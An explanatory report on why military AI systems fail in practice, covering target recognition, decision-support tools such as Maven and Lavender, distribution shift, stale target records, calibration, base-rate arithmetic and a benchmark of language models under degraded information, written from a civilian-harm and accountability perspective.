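# Why military AI fails in practice

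## What does military AI do, and what counts as a failure?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks such as recognising a tank in drone video, ranking targets, steering a boat or summarising intelligence reports. Most of the systems now under debate learn from data. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the term for techniques that extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and they separate these from older military software that follows rules written by a programmer. A rule-based program that calculates an aircraft's range always gives the same answer for the same fuel level and speed, and an engineer can check its formula. A learned model that picks out aircraft in photographs has no short formula to check. Its behaviour depends on the pictures it was trained on, and its makers often cannot explain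 a particular answer.

Militaries have used computerised decision aids since the 1970s. Machine learning came into major use with Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because it had far more drone footage than its analysts could watch. By 2026 the scale was much larger. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, that US forces used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours.

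The word "AI" covers very different machines. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the word from debates about military AI as far as possible, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. A drone that strikes the wrong truck and a language model that invents a reference need different fixes. Most military AI falls into four uses.

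### Four uses

Target recognition is the automatic classification of objects in images or other sensor data, for example as a tank or a truck. In *What is the kill chain*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that its Avengers software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. The software is based on a set of 5 million labelled frames from combat missions. The 70% is the ministry's claim about its own product, and it isn't a full measure of accuracy because the ministry gives no figure for how often Avengers marks something harmless as equipment.

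A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software, made by the American company Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, one US command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff.

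Autonomous vehicles and weapons act on their own sensor data. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no radio link, which would make it autonomous. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive says an operator must still approve each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same drone could therefore fall in either class, depending on how its owner runs it. The US Army also wants to speed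 up the fielding of autonomous supply boats, obstacle-breaching machines and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do some of the reading, drafting and planning at a military headquarters. Inside Maven, a tool called Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process. CSIS reports that the underlying model has been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude after a contract dispute. This staff work overlaps with targeting. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from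 image recognition.

### The kill chain, and where people decide

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Ukrainian ministry counts six steps. Here they are for an imaginary artillery gun at the edge of a wood, with software of the kind that Ukraine and the United States now use:

1. Find. A drone films the wood and a recognition model draws a box around the gun. An analyst accepts the label or throws it out.
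2. Fix. Software helps to establish the coordinates. Someone has to confirm what the object is and whether it is still a working gun.
3. Track. Software follows the gun from frame to frame. People mostly watch.
4. Target. The system lists the aircraft and weapons within reach and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, and a military lawyer may advise on the expected harm to civilians.
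5. Engage. A commander gives the order. The weapon may steer itself from then on. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal.
6. Assess. Video shows the damage, and a person decides whether to strike again.

Before automation, Ukrainian forces could take 15 to 20 minutes or more to fire the first shot after an observer sighted a gun, which might have moved by then. The software's main purpose is to cut that delay. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of Maven in which Stanley used three mouse clicks to add an object on the screen to the targeting workflow.

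Officials usually point to step five when they describe human control. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the software shapes the choice before the human enters it, by selecting what to show and in what order. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, makes the same point with a fictional strike. An analyst has three minutes to decide whether a man belongs to the enemy army. A scoring model has rated him seven out of ten, which is the cut-off. His message came through machine translation, and the duty translator is unavailable. The analyst reads part of the file and confirms. These small decisions all come before anyone orders a strike. Airwars wrote the story to make a case, so it doesn't show how often analysts behave this way.

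The division of labour between humans and AI may also change. Bloomberg journalists report in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (NDTV, 2026) that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions and future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

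### Three senses of failure

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, lists causes of failure that include human error, software coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It also lists spoofing, which means sending false signals that a sensor or receiver processes as real. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon kept the 2012 list when it rewrote the directive in 2023. The list is good, but the policy aims to prevent "unintended engagement", which the Federation of American Scientists quotes as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. That definition fits awkwardly when operators hit the building they chose but were wrong about what it was. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems.

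A broader, more useful definition of failure is any case in which software, or people's use of it, contributes to a harmful or mistaken military action, or to a necessary one not being taken. This definition covers three situations.

Software can break its specification. Suppose a targeting program must exclude from its proposed targets every site on the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. After an update, the program skips entries whose names contain an apostrophe, so a listed clinic appears among the proposed targets.

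Software can also meet its specification and still mislead its user. Suppose a recognition model must sort every vehicle into one of twelve military types and attach a score. A farmer tows an irrigation pipe past the camera. The model has no category for tractors, so it returns "towed howitzer, 91%". The analyst reads this as a 91% chance that a howitzer is there, but the score only measures how well "towed howitzer" fits the image relative to the other eleven types.

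A failure can also occur when the output is correct but people ignore or misuse it. For example, a system correctly marks an approaching aircraft as friendly, but the crew ignores the label and fires because the system has already been wrong twice that night. In another case, a screen correctly shows where a truck was forty minutes ago, and an officer fires a missile at that location as if the truck were still there.

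Real cases are harder to sort. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which a contractor testing the model would have scored as a success, but people drew the wrong conclusion from the detection.

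### Words for errors, and where errors come from

The tractor is a false positive, something the system flagged that is not a target. A false negative is a real target that the model misses, such as a howitzer. If Avengers finds 70% of enemy equipment, it misses 30%. Lowering the score required to flag an object generally reduces misses but adds false alarms. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines.

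Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. For example, a model trained to recognize tanks in summer footage may be used to find them in snow, or under netting that did not appear in its training data. Its confidence scores can stay high while its accuracy falls, so the user may get no warning.

Two more terms describe human errors. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An example is the analyst who approves the howitzer without looking at the picture. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as the crew did with the friendly aircraft. A commander who tells the staff to trust the software less may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

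When the analyst approves the tractor, the error takes a few seconds and an inquiry can identify it. Its causes go back two years, to when an acquisition office wrote a list of twelve vehicle types and left out farm machinery. A designer then decided to show the score as a percentage, and the test range had no farms on it. An inquiry that stops at the analyst will recommend more training and leave the twelve categories unchanged. Accident researchers have built theories on this distinction between an immediate error and its earlier causes, which this report discusses with software faults. The distinction bears directly on the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) notes that people have blamed the strike primarily on human error.

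### Five conditions that war makes worse

Many of these failures come from poor information, deception by an opponent, software faults, commercial pressure, and decisions made under stress. Civilian users face the same conditions, usually in a milder form.

Military AI has poorer information to work with than civilian AI because wars are rare and differ from one another. A delivery company collects data every day from the streets its vehicles will drive tomorrow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data about combat is limited and that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces. The enemy deliberately causes much of the gap by hiding what it can and faking the rest. Fraudsters do the same to banks, but a state at war can draw on a military budget to fool sensors.

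Faults in military software are more likely to remain undetected until it is used, because only a war would test it fully. Peacetime trials rarely have a real opponent jamming the radio links, and once fighting starts, engineers have to change the code quickly. All companies that sell software face commercial pressure, but military buyers are few, in a hurry and bound to secrecy, so they are less able than civilian customers to compare products and publish complaints. According to Just Security, defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract, even when those terms are less clear to the people who will operate them.

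Surgeons and pilots also make quick decisions with lives at stake, but soldiers may have to do so after days without proper sleep, while someone is trying to kill them, and knowing that waiting can be as deadly as acting. CSET warns that a system's outputs may affect users' existing biases, especially in stressful situations.

### What evidence exists

Four kinds of evidence bear on these conditions, and each has a weakness. Investigations by journalists, human-rights groups or the armed forces themselves can reconstruct a single event in detail but cannot show how typical it was. Leaked test reports sometimes contain real error rates, but only for one version of one system, and whoever leaked them had a reason to do so. Benchmarks are fixed sets of images or questions with known answers. Anyone can rerun them, but public images are seldom battlefield images. In survey experiments, researchers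 give officers or civilians invented scenarios, vary one detail at random and compare the choices. This is the best way to isolate a cause such as time pressure, but the participants' choices put no lives at risk.

Secrecy limits all four. When DefenseScoop asked how a change in Maven's management might affect its use, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that both also declined to comment on how Maven performed in the Iran war. Some of this secrecy protects real operations. It is harder to justify for the April 2026 targeting doctrine, which is unclassified but which the Pentagon still has not published. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

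The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, and Maven's part in the Barisha strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The Pentagon opened a second review of that strike but never released the results. In some cases the records may not exist. Hehir recounts that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Even an investigator with full clearance could not calculate the software's error rate without a log of which strikes involved it.

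Nadibaidze and colleagues present their findings as indications of trends because, without privileged access, they could rarely identify what a system did in a particular use of force. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions are educated guesses. Most public information about these systems comes from armed forces and suppliers, which have much more reason to release figures on speed and volume than on mistakes. Those figures also change when others repeat them. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (2026) describes the exercise in which 20 people matched the performance of an earlier cell of 2,000 as a case of AI reducing a team of 2,000 to 20.

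## What happens when its information is missing, outdated or contradictory?

Military software can lack good information in four ways, each with its own fix. Suppose a program has to decide whether a truck beside a bridge carries a rocket launcher.

- The training data lack the conditions of the war (distribution shift). The program learned launchers from desert pictures, and this truck stands in snow.
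- An input is missing at the moment of use. Cloud hides the back half of the truck.
- A record was true once. The database lists the yard behind the bridge as a launcher depot, but the army sold it to a furniture company four years ago.
- Sources contradict each other. A satellite image shows a launcher at the bridge, and an intercepted radio call puts it 30 kilometres away.

In all four cases the screen may still read "launcher, 95%".

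### Why the output looks confident

An image classifier usually computes a raw score for each category and then converts the scores into percentages. The standard formula, softmax, gives a category with score s the share e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all categories, so only the gaps between scores affect the result. Suppose a clear desert picture scores 9 for launcher, 6 for tank and 4 for bus, which gives the launcher a share of 95%. A snowy picture that resembles nothing in the training data might score 1, −2 and −4. The gaps are the same, so the launcher's share is again 95%. The low raw scores hinted that no category fitted well, but the percentages don't show this.

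Missing inputs cause trouble because many programs need a value in every field. Designers fill the gap with a default, such as zero or the last reading, which then looks like a measurement. Devices without AI have the same weakness. In an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson described a 2001 US strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset from the enemy's position to its own, and the missile hit the Americans using it.

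When a record is outdated, the software's confidence percentage doesn't measure what the user wants to know. The software can establish with near certainty that the building in the picture is the one on the list, but the building may have changed hands since someone wrote the list.

When software combines contradictory reports, it can overstate the odds by counting the same source twice. Suppose each report, taken alone, shifts the odds by a factor of nine. Two informants say there is a launcher at the bridge, and a drone operator sees an ordinary truck. Starting from even odds, the software calculates 9 × 9 ÷ 9, which gives nine to one for a launcher, or 90%. But both informants heard the story from the same person. Counted once, their report and the drone operator's cancel out, and the probability should be 50%. A user who sees only the 90% cannot tell that the reports disagreed or that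 one source was counted twice.

### Target recognition outside its training conditions

Maven's early models were trained largely on drone video of the Middle East and performed poorly elsewhere. The first version went to Somalia in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of its detections were wrong and that the special operators there disconnected it. It processed each video frame separately, so the boxes marking its detections flickered on and off. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that the system labelled clouds as flying school buses.

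The models improved in Afghanistan but got worse when the scenery changed, as in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, Manson told The Wire China, the models failed to recognise tanks, especially in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing a strike. The Maven team gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the models, and detection scores began to recover. Manson gives no final figure and notes that retraining took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

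The most often quoted figure for Maven comes from tests in which it correctly identified about 60% of objects, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Military Times, citing the same report, adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Bloomberg report came out in February 2024, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) also covered it. Military Times repeated the figure in the present tense in 2026, which makes an old test look current.

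Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2021). Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was about 25%, but its confidence was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Simpson, who blamed the training data.

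The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from the angle. People still usually cite it as a failure on a new viewing angle. The program tested was also experimental, although Military Times later described the result as accuracy "in real conditions".

| System and setting | Reported result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
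| Maven, Somalia, 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Maven, Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Maven, Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Maven, Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Maven, tests published in 2024 | About 60% (human analysts 84%) | Military Times |
| Maven, bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Below 30% | Military Times |
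| Air Force experimental program, new sensor and angle, 2021 | About 25%, at 90% confidence | Defense One |

These figures use different measures. The Somali figure is the share of detections that were wrong. The others seem closer to the share of objects that the software identified correctly, but nobody has published the exact definition or the test images. The human comparison is also unreliable. Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its models partly because it had no baseline for people. She wrote both the book and Bloomberg's 2024 feature on Maven, so the Maven rows probably all go back to one reporter's sources. Still, in every case a change of scenery or weather cut the success rate by roughly half or more.

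Newer percentages are hard to find. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Maven's performance had "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gave no accuracy figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023 the Pentagon also began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and it has since shown its top general a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. A drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with one camera.

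Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described a similar problem in Ukraine. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but manufacturers have little reason to understate what their products can do. Matviyuk thinks the technology works better in a large offensive, when vehicles are in the open.

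### Records that have gone out of date

The worst known example is the 2026 strike on the school in Minab. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the target coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. US target databases were not linked, which made such an entry harder to catch. A better recognition model could have corrected the record only if someone had used it to compare the old entry with a new picture.

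Target lists become outdated even in peacetime, and an outdated entry looks the same as a current one. If one site in fifty changes its use each year, about 18% of a list's entries will be wrong after ten years without an update. War speeds this up, because families move into warehouses and clinics into basements within days.

A trained model reflects the world at the time of its training data. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recall that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The problem is worse in war because the enemy has a motive to change. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, warns in *Sensing the Threat* that models trained on a fixed dataset can become obsolete quickly as adversaries modify their equipment. An analyst may only need to know that an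 object is a tank, but targeting can depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two similar Russian types. Pierson also complains that Pentagon approval procedures freeze a model once it is approved.

### WARBENCH: language models with facts removed or contradicted

Language models can have the same trouble with written reports. In *WARBENCH* (March 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, and cut long wars down to single engagements. Each model played the commander and drafted a plan. Three language models then marked the plan out of ten, with up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and protecting one's own troops. Dividing by ten gives a score between 0 and 1.

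With the full text, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84. It scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities. The three small models, which can run on a laptop, scored between 0.17 and 0.22.

Li and colleagues then deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the sentences in the scenarios. In a separate version, they replaced the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing and 0.74 with 40% missing, but fell to 0.52 at 60%. Contradictions did more damage sooner. With 40% of the facts contradicted, its score was 0.48, and the small Llama-3.2-3B went from 0.17 to 0.06.

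Li and colleagues drew their explanation from reading the plans. Once more than 40% of the text was gone, the models simplified the problem and did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the sentences about terrain and civilians were missing but the troop numbers remained, the models often just compared the troop numbers. Given conflicting reports, they tended to pick one version and ignore the rest. The researchers don't say how many plans showed either pattern, so their explanation is plausible but not measured.

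The small models were also tested on portable hardware, in this case a gaming laptop. To fit a model on a weak machine, engineers store its internal numbers with fewer digits, a technique called quantisation. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cut the score of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini from 0.22 to 0.12. Legal judgment suffered even more, with the share of Llama-3.2-3B's decisions that complied with the laws of war falling from 31% to 7.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, running uncompressed in a data centre, reached 92%. The small models were still too slow after compression, meeting a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

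This matters because a unit that loses its radio link loses both reports from headquarters and access to large models. But the small models already performed very poorly at full precision. Li and colleagues did not test compression on a good model, so the result is little evidence of how compression would affect one.

### How far to trust the result

Three of the contestants, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the judges, so a third of Claude's score came from Claude. This is a reason to distrust the ranking, but a weaker reason to distrust the falls in scores, because the same judges marked the full and the damaged versions, and a judge that favours its own plans would presumably do so in both. A bigger worry is that nobody checked whether the judges could recognise a good tactical plan. Li and colleagues compared them with human experts only on legal rulings, in 27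 scenarios, where the judges agreed with the experts 89% of the time on average when they used the experts' checklist.

The models date from early 2026, and Li and colleagues call the results a snapshot. Their conclusion overstates one finding by describing a catastrophic collapse when 40% of the information is degraded. That description fits the scenarios with contradictions (0.48) but not the ones with missing text (0.74).

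My main doubt is whether the falling score measures reasoning alone. Deleting 60% of a briefing leaves some questions without an answer. If the sentence that gives the location of the enemy's guns is gone, no officer could choose the right target either, and the study has no human scores for comparison. The contradicted version may be harder still. It replaces facts, so the true report may no longer be anywhere in the text, and weighing the sources carefully would not recover it.

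The marking scheme adds to the problem because it gives no points for asking a question. A model that replied "I can't choose between these two bridges until I know which one the refugees are using" would get nothing for target selection, although a commander might find that answer useful. So WARBENCH's scores don't distinguish a model that plans badly from one that is right to hold back. Judging by the plans, though, the models rarely held back.

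### What a good answer would be

When a military AI system lacks a fact it needs, a useful reply would identify the missing fact, explain how the plan depends on it, and propose a safe action in the meantime. Whether to wait for the fact depends on the stakes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the truck at the bridge is a launcher, and the commander considers hitting a civilian truck 20 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. If an escaped launcher counts as a loss of 1, firing now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. A second drone pass would identify the truck, but there is a 50% chance that a launcher would leave first. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, a tenth as much.

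Now suppose the launcher is about to fire on a town, so that letting it go is as bad as hitting a civilian truck. The expected harm from waiting is 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8, so on these numbers the commander should fire, unless the law or the rules of engagement forbid it. The two cases have the same information and differ only in the commander's view of the stakes, which the software can't supply.

A fairer benchmark would include both scenarios where the remaining text is enough to determine the answer and scenarios where it isn't. It would give points for asking for more information when the text is insufficient and deduct points for asking when it is sufficient, so that a model couldn't score well by always asking.

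### Is war a bad place for machine learning?

Some scholars think these troubles follow from the nature of war. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, starts from the economics of AI. Machine learning makes prediction less expensive, where prediction means filling in missing information from known information. Prediction is useful only with plentiful, representative data and with judgment, meaning a decision about which outcomes matter and how much. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether carrying an umbrella is worth the bother. Companies get both data and judgment from stable institutions, such as shared standards, enforceable contracts and agreed goals, which war breaks down.

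Lindsay then considers eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, large datasets, clear feedback and a pattern that doesn't change quickly. It should tolerate some error, and it should not need long chains of common-sense reasoning, a detailed explanation of each decision, or physical dexterity. Lindsay finds that war makes almost all of these conditions hard to meet. Tolerance for error seems to be the exception, since armies make mistakes all the time, but hostage rescues and nuclear operations can't tolerate them.

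He expects military AI to work best where the work is routine and an institution keeps it stable, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and some intelligence analysis. Probasco and colleagues reach a similar view from the engineering side. They advise commanders to ask whether a system has a clearly defined scope and whether its training data support its conclusions. They also warn that some uncertainty never goes away. After a million flips, we can know that a coin is fair, but we still can't predict the next flip. An enemy's next move is even harder to predict, because the enemy can change it.

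One counterargument is that better models and more sensors are reducing these problems. Pierson argues that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted, need fewer hand-labelled pictures and carry over better to new sensors and terrain. Pierson sees the main barriers as institutional and thinks software should search every image first by default. Radar and infrared sensors can also produce images through cloud that blocks a camera. Industry sources told CSIS that Central Command's version of Maven has gained many more data sources since 2024.

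The recovery in Ukraine shows that fresh data can restore a model's performance in a new landscape. In familiar conditions, software can also outperform people by a wide margin. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran the same video through Maven, the software found him in less than a second. This is only one clip, but it shows why commanders want the tool. Modern War Institute (2026) is more cautious, saying that algorithms can search more than people can, though not necessarily more accurately, and that extra training data stop helping at some point.

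Pierson supports the claim about foundation models with an essay and a Pentagon strategy document, and gives no test results. The data are also harder to get than Pierson implies. A single Maven model could need 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the Maven team wanted to build one to hunt submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its patrol aircraft after every mission. Of more than 1,500 models in 2021 and 2022, the team kept about two dozen for Ukraine.

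More sensors and better models mainly address gaps in training data and live inputs. They do much less to fix a stale record, and more sources also mean more contradictions to resolve. Minab also complicates Lindsay's argument. A fixed building near a known base, in a country the United States has watched for decades, looks like the kind of stable, data-rich problem that should suit software, yet it went wrong because nobody had kept its entry up to date. Lindsay could fairly answer that this upkeep is the institutional work he has in mind.

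### Dates, confidence estimates and abstention

The simplest remedy is to date every record and show the date next to the target. The date should be when someone last checked what the building is used for, which may be years before anyone last edited the file. An armed force could then set a maximum age, and the software would block any target whose last check was older. Some targeting experts also hope to have records automatically compared with public sources, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. If Google Maps shows a school where the database shows a barracks, a person would then check the target. Public maps contain errors too, but they can still show which records need checking.

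Confidence estimates help only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects scored at 90% really are what the label says. In the Air Force test the figure was about 25%. Good calibration in one place doesn't carry over to another, so a unit has to check again when the season, the terrain or the sensor changes. The check need not take long. If the true accuracy is 25%, a hand check of 100 randomly chosen detections will nearly always give a result between 15 and 35%, far below 90%. Finding out what the 100 objects really were is the hard part. Pierson notes that the US military has little doctrine on handling confidence scores.

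Abstention means that the software returns "unknown" instead of a guess. The simplest version withholds any answer that scores below a chosen threshold, but it lets through wrong answers with high scores. In the Air Force case, a threshold of 80% would not have stopped a program that gave its wrong answers scores of 90%. A more robust version also checks how much the new image differs from the training images, and abstains when the difference is large. Both versions find fewer real targets and leave analysts more images to examine by hand. If the analysts don't have time to examine them, they will in practice treat "unknown" as either "ignore" or "approve".

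Retraining on local data is the only one of these remedies with a wartime result, and the published evidence shows only that scores "started to come back up" in Ukraine. Better evidence would have to come from military units. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that each unit appoint an officer to document the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as the services already do for accidents.

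## What does an error rate mean when software proposes thousands of targets?

A commander who receives a list of 1,000 proposed targets needs to know how many of them are real. "The software is 90% accurate" doesn't answer this, because people use that phrase for four different measurements:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags. At 90%, it misses one combatant in ten.
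- Specificity is the share of harmless people or objects that it leaves alone. At 90%, it flags one civilian in ten.
- Precision is the share of flagged people or objects that are real targets. This is the number the commander needs.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all the software's answers that are right, whether it flagged someone or not. It can be high for a useless program. If 3% of a population are combatants, a program that never flags anyone is right 97% of the time.

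### How the base rate changes the answer

Precision depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. If p is the base rate, or share of real targets, then:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of the population who are combatants and get flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share who are civilians and get flagged by mistake.

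Suppose an army screens 100,000 people, of whom 3,000 are combatants. Program A is "90% accurate" in that it flags 90% of the combatants (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Program B flags just as many combatants, but its maker calls it "90% accurate" because 90% of the people it flags are combatants.

| | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combatants flagged | 2,700 | 2,700 |
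| Combatants missed | 300 | 300 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 300 |
| Specificity | 90% | 99.7% |
| Precision | 22% | 90% |

Program A wrongly flags 32 times as many civilians as program B. Its 10% error rate applies to 97,000 civilians, so it wrongly flags about 9,700 of them, more than the number of combatants it finds.

Precision also changes when the same program is used in a different place. Program A's precision would be 90% in a barracks where half the people are combatants, but under 3% in a town where 0.3% are. A commander could therefore learn very little about strikes in the town from a test in the barracks.

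Israeli intelligence ran into a version of this problem with intercepted phone calls. According to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb. The software couldn't distinguish the code from ordinary mentions of the fruit, which are far more common.

Precision falls again when an army lowers the score at which the software flags someone. Suppose program B's users lower the cut-off until the program adds 2,000 names. Only 300 combatants were still missing from the list, so at least 1,700 of the new names are civilians. Precision is at most 15% for the new names, and it drops from 90% to at most 60% for the whole list.

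### What +972 Magazine alleged about Lavender

The best-known "90%" figure in military AI concerns Lavender, one of two tools that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in the Gaza war that began on 7 October 2023. Lavender deals with people, while the other tool, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets. The IDF confirms that it uses both but disputes much of what journalists have reported about them.

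The main allegations come from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

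About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A separate check of the expected harm to civilians followed.

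The staff drew their sample from people already flagged, so the 90% is a precision, as in program B. The size of the list supports this interpretation. Even if the two groups had 50,000 members between them, about 2.25 million of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were not members. A specificity of 90% would have put about 225,000 of these non-members on the list, more than it contained.

Critics are therefore wrong to apply program A's 22% to Lavender. But at 90% precision, a list of 37,000 people still includes 3,700 who were wrongly marked for possible attack, even though the specificity is about 99.8%.

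The estimate of 3,700 wrong names is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true precision could, by chance, be anywhere from about 87% to 93%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 wrong names. A bigger problem is that the sample and the peak list may have used different thresholds. The same officer told +972 Magazine that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold, and that it attacked at a lower one on days without enough targets. The names this added were probably wrong more often than those in the sample.

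It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its armed wing, since Hamas also ran ministries and a police force. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a flagged rescue worker as correct.

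The 90% also doesn't cover the later steps of the kill chain. The officer who described the 20-second check said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Suppose the software identifies the right man 90% of the time, the phone is still his 90% of the time, and he is still in the building 90% of the time when the bomb lands. If these errors are independent, the right man is in the building in about 73% of strikes.

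*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes a failure at the last of these steps. In November 2023, the air force attacked a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

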